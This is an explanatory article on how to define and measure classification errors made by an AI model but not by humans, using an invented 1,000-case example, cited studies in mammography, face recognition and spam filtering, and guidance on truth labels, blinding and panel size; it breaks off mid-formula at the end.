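# Errors made by an AI model but not by humans: defining and measuring them in binary classification

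## Sorting errors into the model's, the human's and those they share

Binary classification is the task of giving each case one of two answers, usually written "yes" and "no". An email is spam or it is not; a scan shows a tumour or it does not; two photographs show the same person or different people. People and machine-learning models both do this work, often on the same cases, and both make mistakes. A *model-only error* is a case that the model gets wrong and the human gets right. Turn that round and it is a *human-only error*. A *shared error* is a case that both get wrong. (Some authors say "non-human error" for a model-only error, though Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, apply the phrase to a kind of mistake, such as confusing a cat with a dog, rather than to the result of a comparison with a person.)

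### The basic terms

Most models produce a score rather than a direct "yes" or "no", so somebody has to choose a *threshold*, the cut-off for counting a score as a "yes". Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. Both go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if it is 0.95.

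An answer is an error if it differs from the *truth label*, the answer that counts as correct, such as the result of a biopsy or of a year's follow-up. Truth labels can be mistaken, but we assume for now that they are correct. A *false positive* is a "yes" where the truth is "no", like a legitimate email in the spam folder. A *false negative*, or miss, is a "no" where the truth is "yes", like spam in the inbox. Raising the threshold makes the model answer "yes" less often, which tends to reduce its false positives and increase its false negatives.

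The *base rate* is the share of cases whose true answer is "yes". It limits how many errors of each kind can occur, because only a true "no" can become a false positive and only a true "yes" can become a miss. Researchers often choose the base rate. In *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI system on the mammograms of 454 women who had developed cancer in the second breast and 454 similar women who had not. The base rate was therefore 50%, although the yearly risk for such women is between 0.3% and 1.0%. The system wrongly flagged 28 of the women without cancer. At that rate, false positives would far outnumber misses in an ordinary clinic, where the vast majority of women do not have cancer.

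### What two accuracy figures cannot show

In an invented example that later calculations will also use, a model and a human each judge the same 1,000 cases, of which 200 are truly positive and 800 truly negative. The model misses 30 positives and raises 48 false alarms, for a total of 78 errors and an accuracy of 92.2%. The human misses 40 positives and raises 64 false alarms, for a total of 104 errors and an accuracy of 89.6%.

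On these figures, the human might have avoided any number of the model's 78 errors, from none to all. If the human also got all 78 of those cases wrong, along with 26 others, the model has no errors of its own. If the two never failed on the same case, all 78 errors are model-only. Knowing the false positives and false negatives separately does not narrow the range, because the human's 40 misses could include all of the model's 30 or none of them, and the human's 64 false alarms could include all of the model's 48 or none. *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, by Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, describes these extremes as total overlap, where both fail on the same cases, and perfect complementarity, where the human easily handles whatever is hard for the machine.

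The more accurate of two judges may still miss cases that the other gets right. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, take a machine that finds 95% of diseased patients and a human who finds 85%. Among 100 diseased patients, the five that the machine misses may or may not be among the fifteen that the human misses. Toma and Yusupov expect the two sets of correct diagnoses to overlap only partly in practice. One of their reasons is that colonoscopy software flags folds of tissue, stool residue and reflections that an experienced endoscopist dismisses. Their expectation is plausible for medicine, but the two rates are also consistent with the machine finding every patient the human finds, so measuring the overlap requires comparing their diagnoses case by case.

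*Screening mammography performance according to breast density* reports on 143 breast cancers diagnosed within a year of a screening mammogram. Radiologists detected 100 of them and an AI algorithm detected 96, but they had only 79 in common. The radiologists alone detected 21, the algorithm alone detected 17, and both missed 26.

In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) built decision aids that were equally accurate but made errors on different cases. They asked about 100 people per task to judge 50 cases (in one task, whether the person in a photograph was over 21) and noted which cases people tended to get wrong. They then created each aid's answers by flipping some of the true ones. Three aids for the age task were each wrong on 24% of the photographs, so their accuracy could not distinguish them. One made all its errors on photographs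 that people also found hard, another on the photographs that people found easiest, and a third on photographs chosen at random.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) compared image-recognition networks with people and already distinguished making a similar *number* of errors from making errors on the same *inputs*. They were following David Green's "molecular psychophysics", which aims to predict a person's response to each stimulus instead of an average over many. They wanted to know whether networks and brains use the same strategy, which is harder to establish than who errs on which inputs but requires the same case-by-case records. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) explains in statistical terms that accuracy constrains only the average of a model's right and wrong answers, while the match between which cases are hard for the model and which are hard for people can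 vary independently.

The gap persists in newer systems. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) compared 18 language models with human raters and found that people tended to do best on the kinds of question where the models did worst (the rank correlation across 19 subcategories was −0.64). This shows that what is hard for people can differ greatly from what is hard for models. The size of the correlation is weak evidence about ordinary work, however, because the questions were not all yes-or-no and their writers were trying to make models fail.

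### The eight-cell table

The remedy is to keep the truth, the model's answer and the human's answer together for each case. Each of these has two possible values, which makes eight combinations. Here is the invented example again, with every case in its cell.

| Truth | Model | Human | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 148 | both right |
| yes | no | yes | 12 | model-only false negative |
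| yes | yes | no | 22 | human-only false negative |
| yes | no | no | 18 | shared false negative |
| no | no | no | 704 | both right |
| no | yes | no | 32 | model-only false positive |
| no | no | yes | 48 | human-only false positive |
| no | yes | yes | 16 | shared false positive |

Of the 78 errors the model made, 44 were its alone (12 misses and 32 false alarms), and the human also made the other 34. The human made another 70 errors that the model did not.

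Because there are only two possible answers, the model and the human give the same answer whenever both are wrong. When they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. They agree on 886 of the 1,000 cases, and we need the truth column to identify the 34 of those on which both are wrong.

The top and bottom halves of the table are best read separately, because the split can be quite different in each. Jung and colleagues' 454 cancers divide into 205 that both the AI system and the radiologists found, 66 that only the system found, 38 that only the radiologists found and 145 that neither found. Only 38 of the system's 183 misses were therefore its own, but 25 of its 28 false positives were, since radiologists had read those cases as negative. The radiologists used ultrasound alongside the mammogram, so they had more information than the system. Some of the cancers were also not visible on the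 mammogram, which raises the number of shared misses regardless of how either the system or the radiologists read an image.

*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* found that most of the model's own errors were misses. The children had osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease of brittle bones. Five or more radiologists contradicted the AI tool in 86 instances. The tool was wrong in 76 of them (52 misses and 24 false alarms), and the radiologists were wrong in the other ten (three misses and seven false alarms). A count of disagreements leaves out shared errors, so it cannot give the tool's total number of errors.

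The counts in the table also apply to only one model threshold. Raising the threshold can change some of the model's answers from "yes" to "no", while the human's answers stay the same. When the true label is negative, these changes turn model-only false positives into cases both get right, and shared false positives into human-only ones. When the true label is positive, they turn cases both got right into model-only misses, and human-only misses into shared ones. The number of cases that change in each way depends on the model's scores for them.

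In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), reviewers looked at pairs of photographs of different people that a face recognition algorithm had wrongly matched, at three ranges of threshold. They accepted between 8.5% and 21% of the pairs as the same person, depending on the range. A higher threshold leaves fewer false positives, but reviewers found those harder to spot, so people are more likely to share the errors that remain.

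*When is using AI the rational choice* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) has a table of the same shape, but it cross-tabulates the truth with the decision a person makes with the AI's help and the decision the same person would have made without it. In the table above, the human has not seen the model's answers. Lehner and Yeo call a wrong decision that the person would have got right unaided a *counterfactual miss*. A model-only error is a mistake in the model's own answer, and it need not lead to a counterfactual miss; a radiologist who overrules the mistaken model, for example, loses only time.

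### Why the split matters

Suppose an organisation replaces the human in the example with the model. Errors fall from 104 to 78, a net improvement of 26, because the model avoids 70 of the human's errors but makes 44 new ones on cases the human would have got right. If each case is a person, the model correctly identifies 22 people whose condition the human would have missed and avoids false alarms for 48 others. But it misses the condition in 12 people the human would have identified and gives false alarms to 32 others. If the human would also have made all 78 of the model's errors, the accuracy figures would be the same, but nobody would be worse off after the replacement.

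Patrick Lin (2013) applied the same arithmetic to road deaths in *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier Than You Think*. If driverless cars halved the roughly 32,000 road deaths a year in the United States, the net saving of 16,000 lives might consist of 20,000 people saved and 4,000 new victims. In a more extreme case, a net saving of 1,000 could mean saving all 32,000 and killing 31,000 others, which Lin doubts people would be quick to accept. He also offers a counterargument: if chance picks today's victims, there is no particular reason why they should die rather than somebody else, and nobody has a right to be spared bad luck.

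That reply depends on the victims being arbitrary, and the victims of a model's own errors may not be. Of the 38 cancers that only the radiologists found in Jung and colleagues' study, 26 (68%) were in women who had previously had breast-conserving surgery, compared with 27 of the 66 (41%) that only the AI system found. The researchers suspect that surgical scars in the images caused the system's misses, but they did not test this. Cancer size may also matter. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025), the cancers that an AI system missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that human readers missed. With only 15 cancers in one group and 11 in the other, this difference is little more than a lead to follow up. If patterns like these hold, switching from a human to a model moves the risk from one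 recognisable group of patients to another.

New errors can also matter more to the public than the old ones they replace. Lehner and Yeo give the example of the self-driving taxis that General Motors' subsidiary Cruise ran in San Francisco. In a September 2023 safety comparison, the taxis had 94% fewer at-fault accidents than human-driven ride-hail cars. About a week later, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked them into the path of a Cruise taxi, which stopped, then pulled over to the side of the road and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. California withdrew the taxis' licence and GM took them off the road everywhere, although Lehner and Yeo point out that the accident did not contradict the safety statistics. They count it as an error that a human driver would not have made, which is plausible but can't be confirmed without a human driver in the same situation for comparison.

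## Choosing what counts as an error only the model makes

Someone who says that no human driver would have dragged the pedestrian, as the Cruise taxi did, might be comparing the taxi with a particular taxi driver, most drivers, a driver picked at random, or an imagined sensible driver. Each comparison gives a different definition of a model-only error, and a model can make many such errors under one definition and hardly any under another.

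### Where the term comes from

Baeza-Yates and Estévez-Almenzar (2022), in *The Relevance of Non-Human Errors in Machine Learning*, gave the term "non-human error" a formal definition. Estévez Almenzar (2025) restates it in a chapter, based on that paper, of the doctoral thesis *Human Reliance on Decision Support Systems in High-Risk Scenarios*. The definition uses three sets of cases: S, those whose true answer is "yes"; T, those to which the model answers "yes"; and E, those to which the human answers "yes". The set M of non-human errors is then

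M = (T ∩ not-E ∩ not-S) ∪ (not-T ∩ E ∩ S).

The first bracket contains the model-only false positives and the second contains the model-only false negatives, so M has 32 + 12 = 44 members in the invented set of 1,000 cases.

This compares two sets of answers but leaves open who "the human" is. Estévez Almenzar then asks how far an answer has to be from human logic to count as non-human, but uses a different definition in the experiment. An image classifier sorted photographs of cats and dogs into 37 breeds and made 241 errors. Estévez Almenzar counts an error as non-human if the classifier mistook a dog for a cat or a cat for a dog, which happened eight times. The chapter describes this count as a lower bound, because people would also avoid some of the confusions between breeds. That is true only if people would have classified all eight photographs correctly as cats or dogs, which is likely,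 but the experiment did not test it.

### Four definitions

The simplest option is to choose one person and count a model's error as model-only if that person judged the same case correctly. This requires only one human answer per case, and the eight-cell table works this way. The main weakness of this option is that someone who guesses on a yes-or-no question will be right half the time, so about half of the model's errors on cases beyond any human would count as model-only. A tired person may also get an easy case wrong, and if the model does too, its error counts as shared instead of model-only.

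A panel reduces the role of luck. Under the majority definition, an error is model-only if most of the panel got the case right. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues use a similar definition in their face recognition study. Three people rated each pair of photographs on a five-point scale from "No" to "Yes", and the average rating served as the human answer. An average can differ from a majority vote. For example, two answers of "Probably not" and one of "Yes" average to "Not sure", although the majority leaned towards "no".

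Under the majority definition, whether an error counts as model-only depends on the size of the panel. Suppose that the model gets a certain case wrong and 60% of people would get it right. One person chosen at random is right with a probability of 60%, the majority of a random panel of five with a probability of 68%, and the majority of a panel of 101 with a probability of 98%. A large panel therefore makes the error almost certain to count as model-only, although the case is no easier for people. If 60% of people would get the case wrong, a large panel makes the error almost certain to count as shared. The majority definition also fails if the panel's vote supplies the truth label, because the majority is then always counted as right and every error the model makes is model-only.

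A graded definition avoids the vote. Let m(x) be the chance that the model errs on case x, and h(x) the chance that a randomly chosen person does. The chance that the model errs and the person doesn't is

m(x)(1 − h(x)),

and the average of this over all cases is the rate of model-only errors. Multiplying the two chances is legitimate as long as neither the model nor the person sees the other's answer. For a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same image, m(x) is either 0 or 1. A language model may answer differently from one run to the next, so if it errs on a case in half of its runs and 20% of people err on it, the case contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of an error.

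In the lecture slides *The Limitations of Data, ML & Us*, Baeza-Yates (2026) acknowledges that many people make mistakes similar to those of AI systems, but says human errors are noisy while AI errors are systematic. The graded definition suits this difference. If one radiologist in a hundred overlooks an obvious tumour, a model that misses it every time still receives 0.99 of a model-only error, even though some humans miss it too.

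Estimating h(x) for individual cases takes many people, but one randomly chosen person per case is enough to get the average right in the long run. This is because the graded rate is what the named-person definition would give if a new person were drawn for each case. The graded definition cannot produce a list of model-only errors. A total of 2.8 might come from three errors that hardly any person would make, or from 28 errors on very hard cases that nine in ten people would make too.

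The fourth definition uses no human answers. Someone decides in advance that no sensible person would make a certain kind of mistake, and every error of that kind counts as non-human. The cat-and-dog experiment used this definition. *Wizard of Errors* (2023), a paper on how designers can simulate machine learning failures, has a similar category of "wild errors", meaning wrong predictions that appear unrelated to the correct answer. A rule like this takes little work to apply and gives the same result whoever applies it. But if people do make that kind of mistake, the procedure won't reveal it.

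### The same five errors under each definition

Ana and four other people each sort 100 emails into spam and legitimate mail, and so does a spam filter. The filter gets 95 right. Before anyone sees the results, their employer decides that no sensible person would put a message from a co-worker in the spam folder. These are the filter's five errors:

| Email | Truth | Filter | Ana | People right, of five | Covered by the employer's rule |
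|---|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Reminder from a dentist | legitimate | spam | right | 5 | no |
| Newsletter the reader had ordered | legitimate | spam | wrong | 4 | no |
| Fake parcel notice | spam | legitimate | wrong | 3 | no |
| Co-worker's message with only a link | legitimate | spam | right | 2 | yes |
| Well-forged invoice | spam | legitimate | wrong | 0 | no |

Compared with Ana, the filter made two non-human errors, the dentist's reminder and the co-worker's link. Compared with the majority, it made three, which were the reminder, the newsletter and the parcel notice. If the five people represent people in general, the graded count is 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0 = 2.8, or a rate of 0.028 over the 100 emails. The other 95 emails add nothing because the filter got them right. Under the employer's rule, it made only one non-human error.

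The graded count is also the average of the counts obtained by using each of the five people in turn as the named person. Ana's count is two, below the average of three for the other four. The only error the rule counts is the co-worker's link, which three of the five people also took for spam. The rule does not cover the dentist's reminder, which all five got right.

### A rule that measures severity

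Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates apply a rule of this kind on a larger scale to train a program that looks for a classifier's worst errors and changes them. They group the classes into two superclasses, such as cat and dog or benign and malignant. Confusing two classes within a superclass counts as a "human-like" error, and confusing classes from different superclasses counts as a "non-human" one. As they argue, this removes subjective ambiguity. It also spares them from asking people about thousands of images.

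The share of errors that the rule counts as non-human also varies widely between experiments. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates's classifier made 4,280 errors on 18,500 photographs of cats and dogs from the web, and in 1,843 of them (43%) it confused a cat with a dog. The share was 3% in the earlier experiment, which used the same 37 breeds but a different classifier. They say that the new photographs are probably more complex than those the classifier learned from. If so, people might also have struggled with some of them. The rule would count an error as non-human even if the photograph was blurred, had the wrong label or showed both animals.

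The problem is clearer in medicine. On a set of skin lesion images, the classifier made 314 errors, and 220 of them crossed the line between benign and malignant, with 67 malignant lesions called benign and 153 benign ones called malignant. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates concede that people may make some of these errors too, but reply that the method still works because it targets harmful errors. That is a good defence of the method, but it also means that "non-human" is the wrong word, because the rule selects errors by how serious they are, and doctors can make serious errors often. The superclass rule would count all 183 cancers that the AI system missed in Jung and colleagues' study as non-human errors, although the radiologists also missed 145 of them.

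In a companion paper, *Risk-Calibrated Learning*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) make the severity explicit. They call crossing the same line "semantic incoherence" and build it into a classifier's training through a table of penalties. In their main experiments, confusing two benign or two malignant conditions has a weight of 1, a false alarm 5 and a missed malignancy 20. These are reasonable priorities for a classifier to learn. However, the paper's example of semantic incoherence is a model calling a "clearly" benign mole malignant, and the rule doesn't check whether a mole is clearly benign, so it gives the same penalty when the mole is one that dermatologists disagree about.

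Estévez Almenzar argues that people are used to human errors, so the errors least like those are harder to expect, explain and control, and are therefore riskier. This seems right for someone who supervises a model and has to guess where it will fail. But familiarity affects the chance of catching an error, not the harm it does if nobody catches it. A missed melanoma is just as dangerous when most dermatologists would have missed it too, and a dentist's reminder in the spam folder is only a nuisance even though no person would have put it there. It's better to sort errors by who makes them and then, separately, weight each by the harm it does.

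The superclass rule doesn't work in a yes-or-no task. If the only answers are "benign" and "malignant", every error crosses from one superclass to the other, so the rule would count all 78 of the model's errors in the invented set as non-human, rather than 44. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates note that their technique depends on having more than two classes. A rule for a binary task has to use a feature of the case instead, such as the sender of an email or the size of a tumour, and researchers can then check the rule against human judgements. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues ran such a check on photographs of different people that a model had wrongly matched. Their annotators rejected the match with more confidence when the two faces seemed to differ in gender or ethnicity, which gives some support for treating such false matches as errors that people are unlikely to make.

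### Only one way to be wrong

If a person labels a photograph of a Siberian husky "malamute" and a model labels it "cat", the set definition counts this as a shared error because both are wrong, even though the two mistakes have little in common. When there are many possible answers, researchers therefore have to decide whether "model-only" means that the human was right or only that the human did not make the same mistake. In binary classification the two meanings are equivalent, because each case has only one wrong answer.

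There is much more to compare when answers are open-ended, as LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) show in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*. They studied puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid by filling in the cells. A solver can get this wrong in many ways. The researchers analysed 6,261 distinct wrong grids from people and 4,166 from AI reasoning models. They started with a short program that solves the puzzle correctly and had a language model propose small edits until the program produced the same wrong grid that a person or model had given.

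This worked for about half of the wrong answers from both people and models, though the edited programs are guesses at what each solver had in mind. In one puzzle, the correct rule picks out the least common object, but one wrong answer fits a program that picks out the rightmost object, which works for the first two examples but not the third. LeGris and colleagues found that both people and models tended to adopt rules that were too simple or explained only some of the examples. The method covers only answers that a few edits can produce, so it is less informative about the other half, which may include the stranger mistakes.

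If the puzzle were instead to say whether a finished grid is correct, almost all of this information would disappear. Two solvers who wrongly answered "yes" would give identical answers whether they had the same false rule in mind or different ones. In a binary task, a model's errors can therefore differ from a human's only in which cases they fall on. A model's error is bizarre if people find the case easy, and finding out whether they do requires having people judge it.

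### Whose performance is the standard

Three of the four definitions need actual people, and the choice of people can matter as much as the choice of definition. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, criticises researchers for treating human accuracy as "whatever number comes out of some ad-hoc testing protocol". In its example, a model's makers announced in 2015 that it was the first to surpass human-level performance, based on a single figure of 5.1% for human error. The textbook questions both how such figures are measured and whether human accuracy is a single thing that can be measured.

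The face recognition study supports that doubt. One person from each of three self-described ethnic groups judged every pair of photographs. On pairs of Black faces, white annotators were wrong 45% of the time and Black annotators 4%. On pairs of white faces, white annotators were wrong 10% of the time and Black annotators 55%. The pattern did not hold for every group, since Asian annotators did worse than Black annotators on Asian faces. A model's error on two Black faces is therefore much more likely to count as model-only if the human comparator is Black rather than white. Pooling the three groups does not solve this problem, because the resulting "typical person" resembles none of them.

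The annotators also disagreed most on the pairs that the models got wrong, where they agreed with one another no more than chance would predict. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues say that "non-human-like" errors can be defined only if people are consistent with one another, and by that standard many of the individual errors have no settled label. They still consider people consistent enough to support one general claim, that false matches are mostly errors people would not make.

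The human's skill also affects the number of model-only errors, but that number is a poor guide to how good the human is. In the invented set, all 78 of the model's errors are model-only when it is compared with an expert who is never wrong. The number falls to 44 with the human in the example, who is 89.6% accurate, and to about 39 with somebody who tosses a coin. The number of human-only errors distinguishes the last two more clearly, since the human in the example makes 70 and the coin-tosser would make about 461.

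Comparing the model with the best expert helps show which of its errors might be avoidable. If a leading radiologist can see a tumour on a scan, the scan contains enough information to find it, and better training might fix the model's failure. But few patients would have had that radiologist, so this comparison overstates what they would lose from a switch to the model. The typical professional is a better standard for measuring that loss. Laypeople are an appropriate standard for tasks that ordinary people do for themselves, such as sorting email, and for judging whether the public will find an error baffling. They are a poor standard for reading mammograms, because most of them would be guessing.

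### Matching the definition to the purpose

An organisation considering replacing people with a model mostly wants to know how many new errors to expect. The graded definition measures this directly, provided that h(x) is based on the people who do the work now, each weighted by the number of cases they handle. The weighting is needed because a case normally goes to whoever is on duty. If two people read every case and a third settles their disagreements, the comparator should be that whole procedure rather than any one reader.

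Engineers who want to repair a model need specific cases to examine, so a panel suits them best. A bare majority is too weak a test, because an error that two people in five would also make is not clearly peculiar to the model. Requiring a larger majority gives a shorter and cleaner list of errors, though even the groups of five or more radiologists in the study of children's fractures were sometimes wrong.

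A specific person is the right comparison when the question is about that person, such as whether a particular doctor should rely on a particular model, or whether the usual reader would have caught a tumour that the model missed. That person must have answered without seeing the model's advice, preferably on enough cases that lucky guesses don't dominate the results.

A rule that identifies these errors by the kind of mistake is for situations where human answers are unavailable, such as when a program has to sort thousands of a model's errors. Whoever writes the rule should have people judge a sample of the cases it picks out, and some that it doesn't, before calling the errors non-human. If the aim is to prevent the most harmful errors, the definition doesn't need to mention humans, and "severe error" is a more accurate name.

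In the invented set, one named person was right on 44 of the model's 78 errors, so those 44 count as model-only. A colleague with the same accuracy might have been right on more or fewer of the 78.

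## Collecting truth labels and human judgements on the same cases

To fill in the eight-cell table, a researcher needs a truth label, a model's answer and at least one human answer for every case. The researcher draws the cases from the population the model will serve, determines their truth labels, has people judge them without seeing the model's answers, gives those people the same information as the model or records the difference, and converts the model's scores to answers using a threshold chosen beforehand. A mistake at any step can add spurious model-only errors to the table or hide real ones.

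### Drawing the cases

A hospital that wants to know how a model will do in routine screening should sample from its own screening patients, not from a teaching collection of memorable scans. A quick check is to compare how often the model flags cases in the sample and in daily use. In the invented set, it flags 218 of the 1,000 cases. If the same model at the same threshold flags 5% of cases in daily use, the sample has too many positives, or too many negatives that look like positives, and the counts won't apply to daily use.

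The sample can also be cleaner than real cases. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) used only high-quality frontal photographs, and they warn that images in real operations are probably worse. Each reviewer saw nine pairs of different people and three pairs of the same person, which may have made them more likely to answer "different". The reviewers did lean that way, recognising only 67% of the same-person pairs, but this may also be because the researchers chose same-person pairs with low similarity scores.

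### Fixing the truth labels

The label should come from a source independent of both the model and the human judges, such as a biopsy or a record of who is in the photograph. Whoever sets the labels should finish before seeing the model's answers, because they may be tempted to side with it in doubtful cases. In *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), a study of anxiety in Arabic social media posts, two annotators labeled 1,000 posts without seeing each other's labels or any model output, and the researchers settled the reference labels without looking at the model's predictions. This kept the model from influencing the labels, but the labels could still be wrong. In the first round, the annotators chose the same category for only 51.1% of the posts.

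The worst choice of label is the human comparator's own answer, which would turn all 114 disagreements in the invented set into model-only errors, including the 70 cases that the model got right. A different expert's answer is better, but only to the extent that the two experts make different mistakes. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of 4,374 chest X-rays with answers from 22 readers and a reference label from a separate team of three radiologists, so no reader is scored against their own answers. But if radiologists in general overlook some faint sign of disease, both the readers and the team will miss it, and a model that detects it will appear to have made a model-only false positive. *TreeAgent* (2026), which tests a system for labelling forestry data against one expert's label per tree, rightly treats the system's score as a measure of agreement with that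 expert rather than of correctness.

How much damage wrong labels do depends on where they fall. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 labels in the invented set, or 5%, are wrong. Reversing a label turns a case that both judges got right into a shared error, and a human-only error into a model-only one (and the other way round). If the mistakes fall at random, 5% of each group changes places, so the expected number of apparent model-only errors is

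0.95 × 44 + 0.05 × 70 = 45.3.

Suppose instead that the labels came from an expert who tends to misjudge the same cases as the human comparator, so that all 50 labelling mistakes fall on the 104 cases the human got wrong. If they were spread evenly over those cases, about 34 would fall on human-only errors and 16 on shared ones.

| | Correct labels | 50 wrong at random | 50 wrong where the human is wrong |
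|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model-only errors | 44 | 45 | 78 |
| Human-only errors | 70 | 69 | 36 |
| Shared errors | 34 | 75 | 18 |
| Both right | 852 | 811 | 868 |

Random mistakes in the truth labels barely change the number of model-only errors but more than double the number of shared errors. Label mistakes that repeat the human's mistakes raise the number of model-only errors from 44 to 78. They also make the human look more accurate than the model (94.6% against 90.4%), when the model is actually more accurate (92.2% against 89.6%).

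Accuracy measured against imperfect labels doesn't show whether a classifier avoids the labellers' errors or repeats them. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the labels are right 90% of the time. A perfect classifier would match 90% of them. So would a classifier that is right only 80% of the time, if it repeated every wrong label and made mistakes on another 10% of the cases. One could calculate the classifier's true accuracy by assuming that its errors are independent of the labellers', but Resnick and colleagues think this assumption is generally unsafe, and a study of which errors coincide would be assuming the answer to its own question.

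Relabelling some of the cases from a better source does reveal bad labels. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* likewise says that observational data alone cannot expose biased labels, and that finding them may take a dedicated experiment. The recheck should include a random sample from every cell of the table. If the researcher rechecks only the model's apparent errors, every correction will be in the model's favour. In the right-hand column above, such a recheck would find the 34 correct answers that had counted as model-only errors, but not the 16 shared errors that had counted as correct.

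Some tasks have no better source, because there is no fact beyond what people think. Whether a comment is dehumanising may be one of them. For these, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring a classifier against one rater at a time and averaging the scores, rather than scoring it against a majority vote. Applied to model-only errors, this means that one person supplies the label, a different person serves as the comparator, and the roles rotate. (Where there is a fact but nobody can establish it, they show that no size of panel is sure to give the right result. A single rater may even rank two classifiers correctly when a panel of three ranks them the wrong way round.)

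It helps to measure how often people agree with each other before counting a model's disagreement with them as error. In the human comparisons that *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) used, people chose between two statements, and two judgements of the same pair matched 75.2% of the time. No scorer could have agreed with more than 87.1% of those judgements, so even the best possible one would have had an "error" rate of 12.9%. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) found that human raters gave the same label only 41–44% of the time. It proposes using fewer labels, with criteria that people can check, and measuring human agreement before scoring any judge against the labels.

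### Keeping the model's answers out of sight

People who see the model's answer tend to move towards it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that, in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge's bail decisions matched a risk tool's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and 75.5% when the judge had. This influence makes the model's errors look more like human errors than they are. If the human in the invented set switched to the model's answer in half of the 114 disagreements, 22 of the 44 model-only errors would become shared errors, and 35 human-only errors would disappear.

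Office records are therefore a risky source of human answers, since staff may have seen the model's score when they judged a case. Staff can also learn the model's answer less directly. In fraud detection, according to Alves and colleagues, a model commonly raises alerts, people review them, and everything else passes automatically. Reviewers then know that the model flagged every case they see. They also never see the cases the model passed, so the records contain none of its misses. In the invented set, people would judge only the 218 cases the model flagged, and the data would lack all 12 model-only false negatives.

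A researcher who suspects a leak can have people judge some of the cases again under strict blinding. A clear drop in their agreement with the model suggests the earlier judgements weren't independent of it.

### Giving both the same information

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposed framework for comparing AI systems with people, recommends giving both the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. Published comparisons seldom include enough detail for a reader to check whether this was done. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports of tests for models that answer questions about images. Of these, 49 gave a human result, but only one stated the time limit for the human participants and only one stated their screen resolution. A person given three seconds and a small screen may miss a detail they would otherwise have seen. If the model misses it too, the error is counted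 as shared rather than as the model's alone.

Experts often have information that the model lacks. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) give the example of a physician who has examined the patient, while the algorithm has only the chest X-ray. A physician who can tell apart two patients with identical X-rays must be using something that isn't in the image. Identical X-rays almost never occur, so Alur and colleagues instead look for groups of patients whom no model of a given type can tell apart. In one X-ray task, human judgement improved on the algorithms in groups that made up nearly 30% of the patients. The physicians may have had extra information or made better use of the same image, and these two explanations call for different repairs.

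A direct way to separate errors caused by missing information from errors caused by the algorithm is to show a second group of experts only what the model received. If they also get a case wrong, the model probably lacked information, and a better algorithm using the same input may not help.

Sometimes the model and the humans should have different information. A hospital deciding whether to replace its doctors with a model should compare the model with doctors working as they normally do, because replacing them would also lose what they learn from examining patients. The study should then report how the information differed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, requires developers to report any differences between the AI's test and the human one.

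### How many people should judge each case

With only one human answer per case, we can't distinguish luck from skill. The named human was right on 44 of the model's 78 errors. Perhaps those 44 cases are easy for everyone and the other 34 are too hard for anyone. Or perhaps all 78 are equally hard, and anyone has a 56% chance of getting each one right. Engineers would have 44 clear failures to study under the first possibility and none under the second.

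A second person's answers can distinguish these two possibilities. If each case is either easy or impossible, the second person will agree with the first on all 78. If everyone has a 56% chance of being right on each case, the two people will agree on about 40, since they will both be right or both be wrong about 51% of the time (0.564² + 0.436²).

To estimate h(x), the chance that a person errs on a particular case, takes more people. If k people judge the case independently and w of them are wrong, the estimate is w/k. Its standard error, which is roughly how far the estimate tends to be from the true value, is

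√(h(1 − h)/k).

When h is 0.4, the standard error is 0.22 with five people, 0.11 with 20 and 0.055 with 80, so halving it takes four times as many people. Five people's answers can show that a case is not trivially easy, but they can't reliably distinguish a case that 40% of people get wrong from one that 60% get wrong.

Collecting more responses per case usually means covering fewer cases. Homan, Korn and colleagues simulated comparisons between two models in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) and found that even five to ten responses per case were too few for many common measures. With a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses on each of fewer cases could give more reliable results. However, they studied ratings with no single right answer, where the aim is to match the spread of human opinion on each case. Pandita, Welty and colleagues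 found in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) that the best number of responses depends on the measure. On two of their datasets, measures that use the whole spread of opinion needed 40 to 100 responses per case, while on a third, simple accuracy did best with one.

For the average rate of model-only errors, where one answer per case can be enough, the best number depends mainly on what the truth labels cost. Let B be the variance between cases in the chance of a model-only error, and W the variance that comes from who happens to judge a case. For a fixed budget, the most precise average comes from about

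k = √((cost of a label / cost of an answer) × (W/B))

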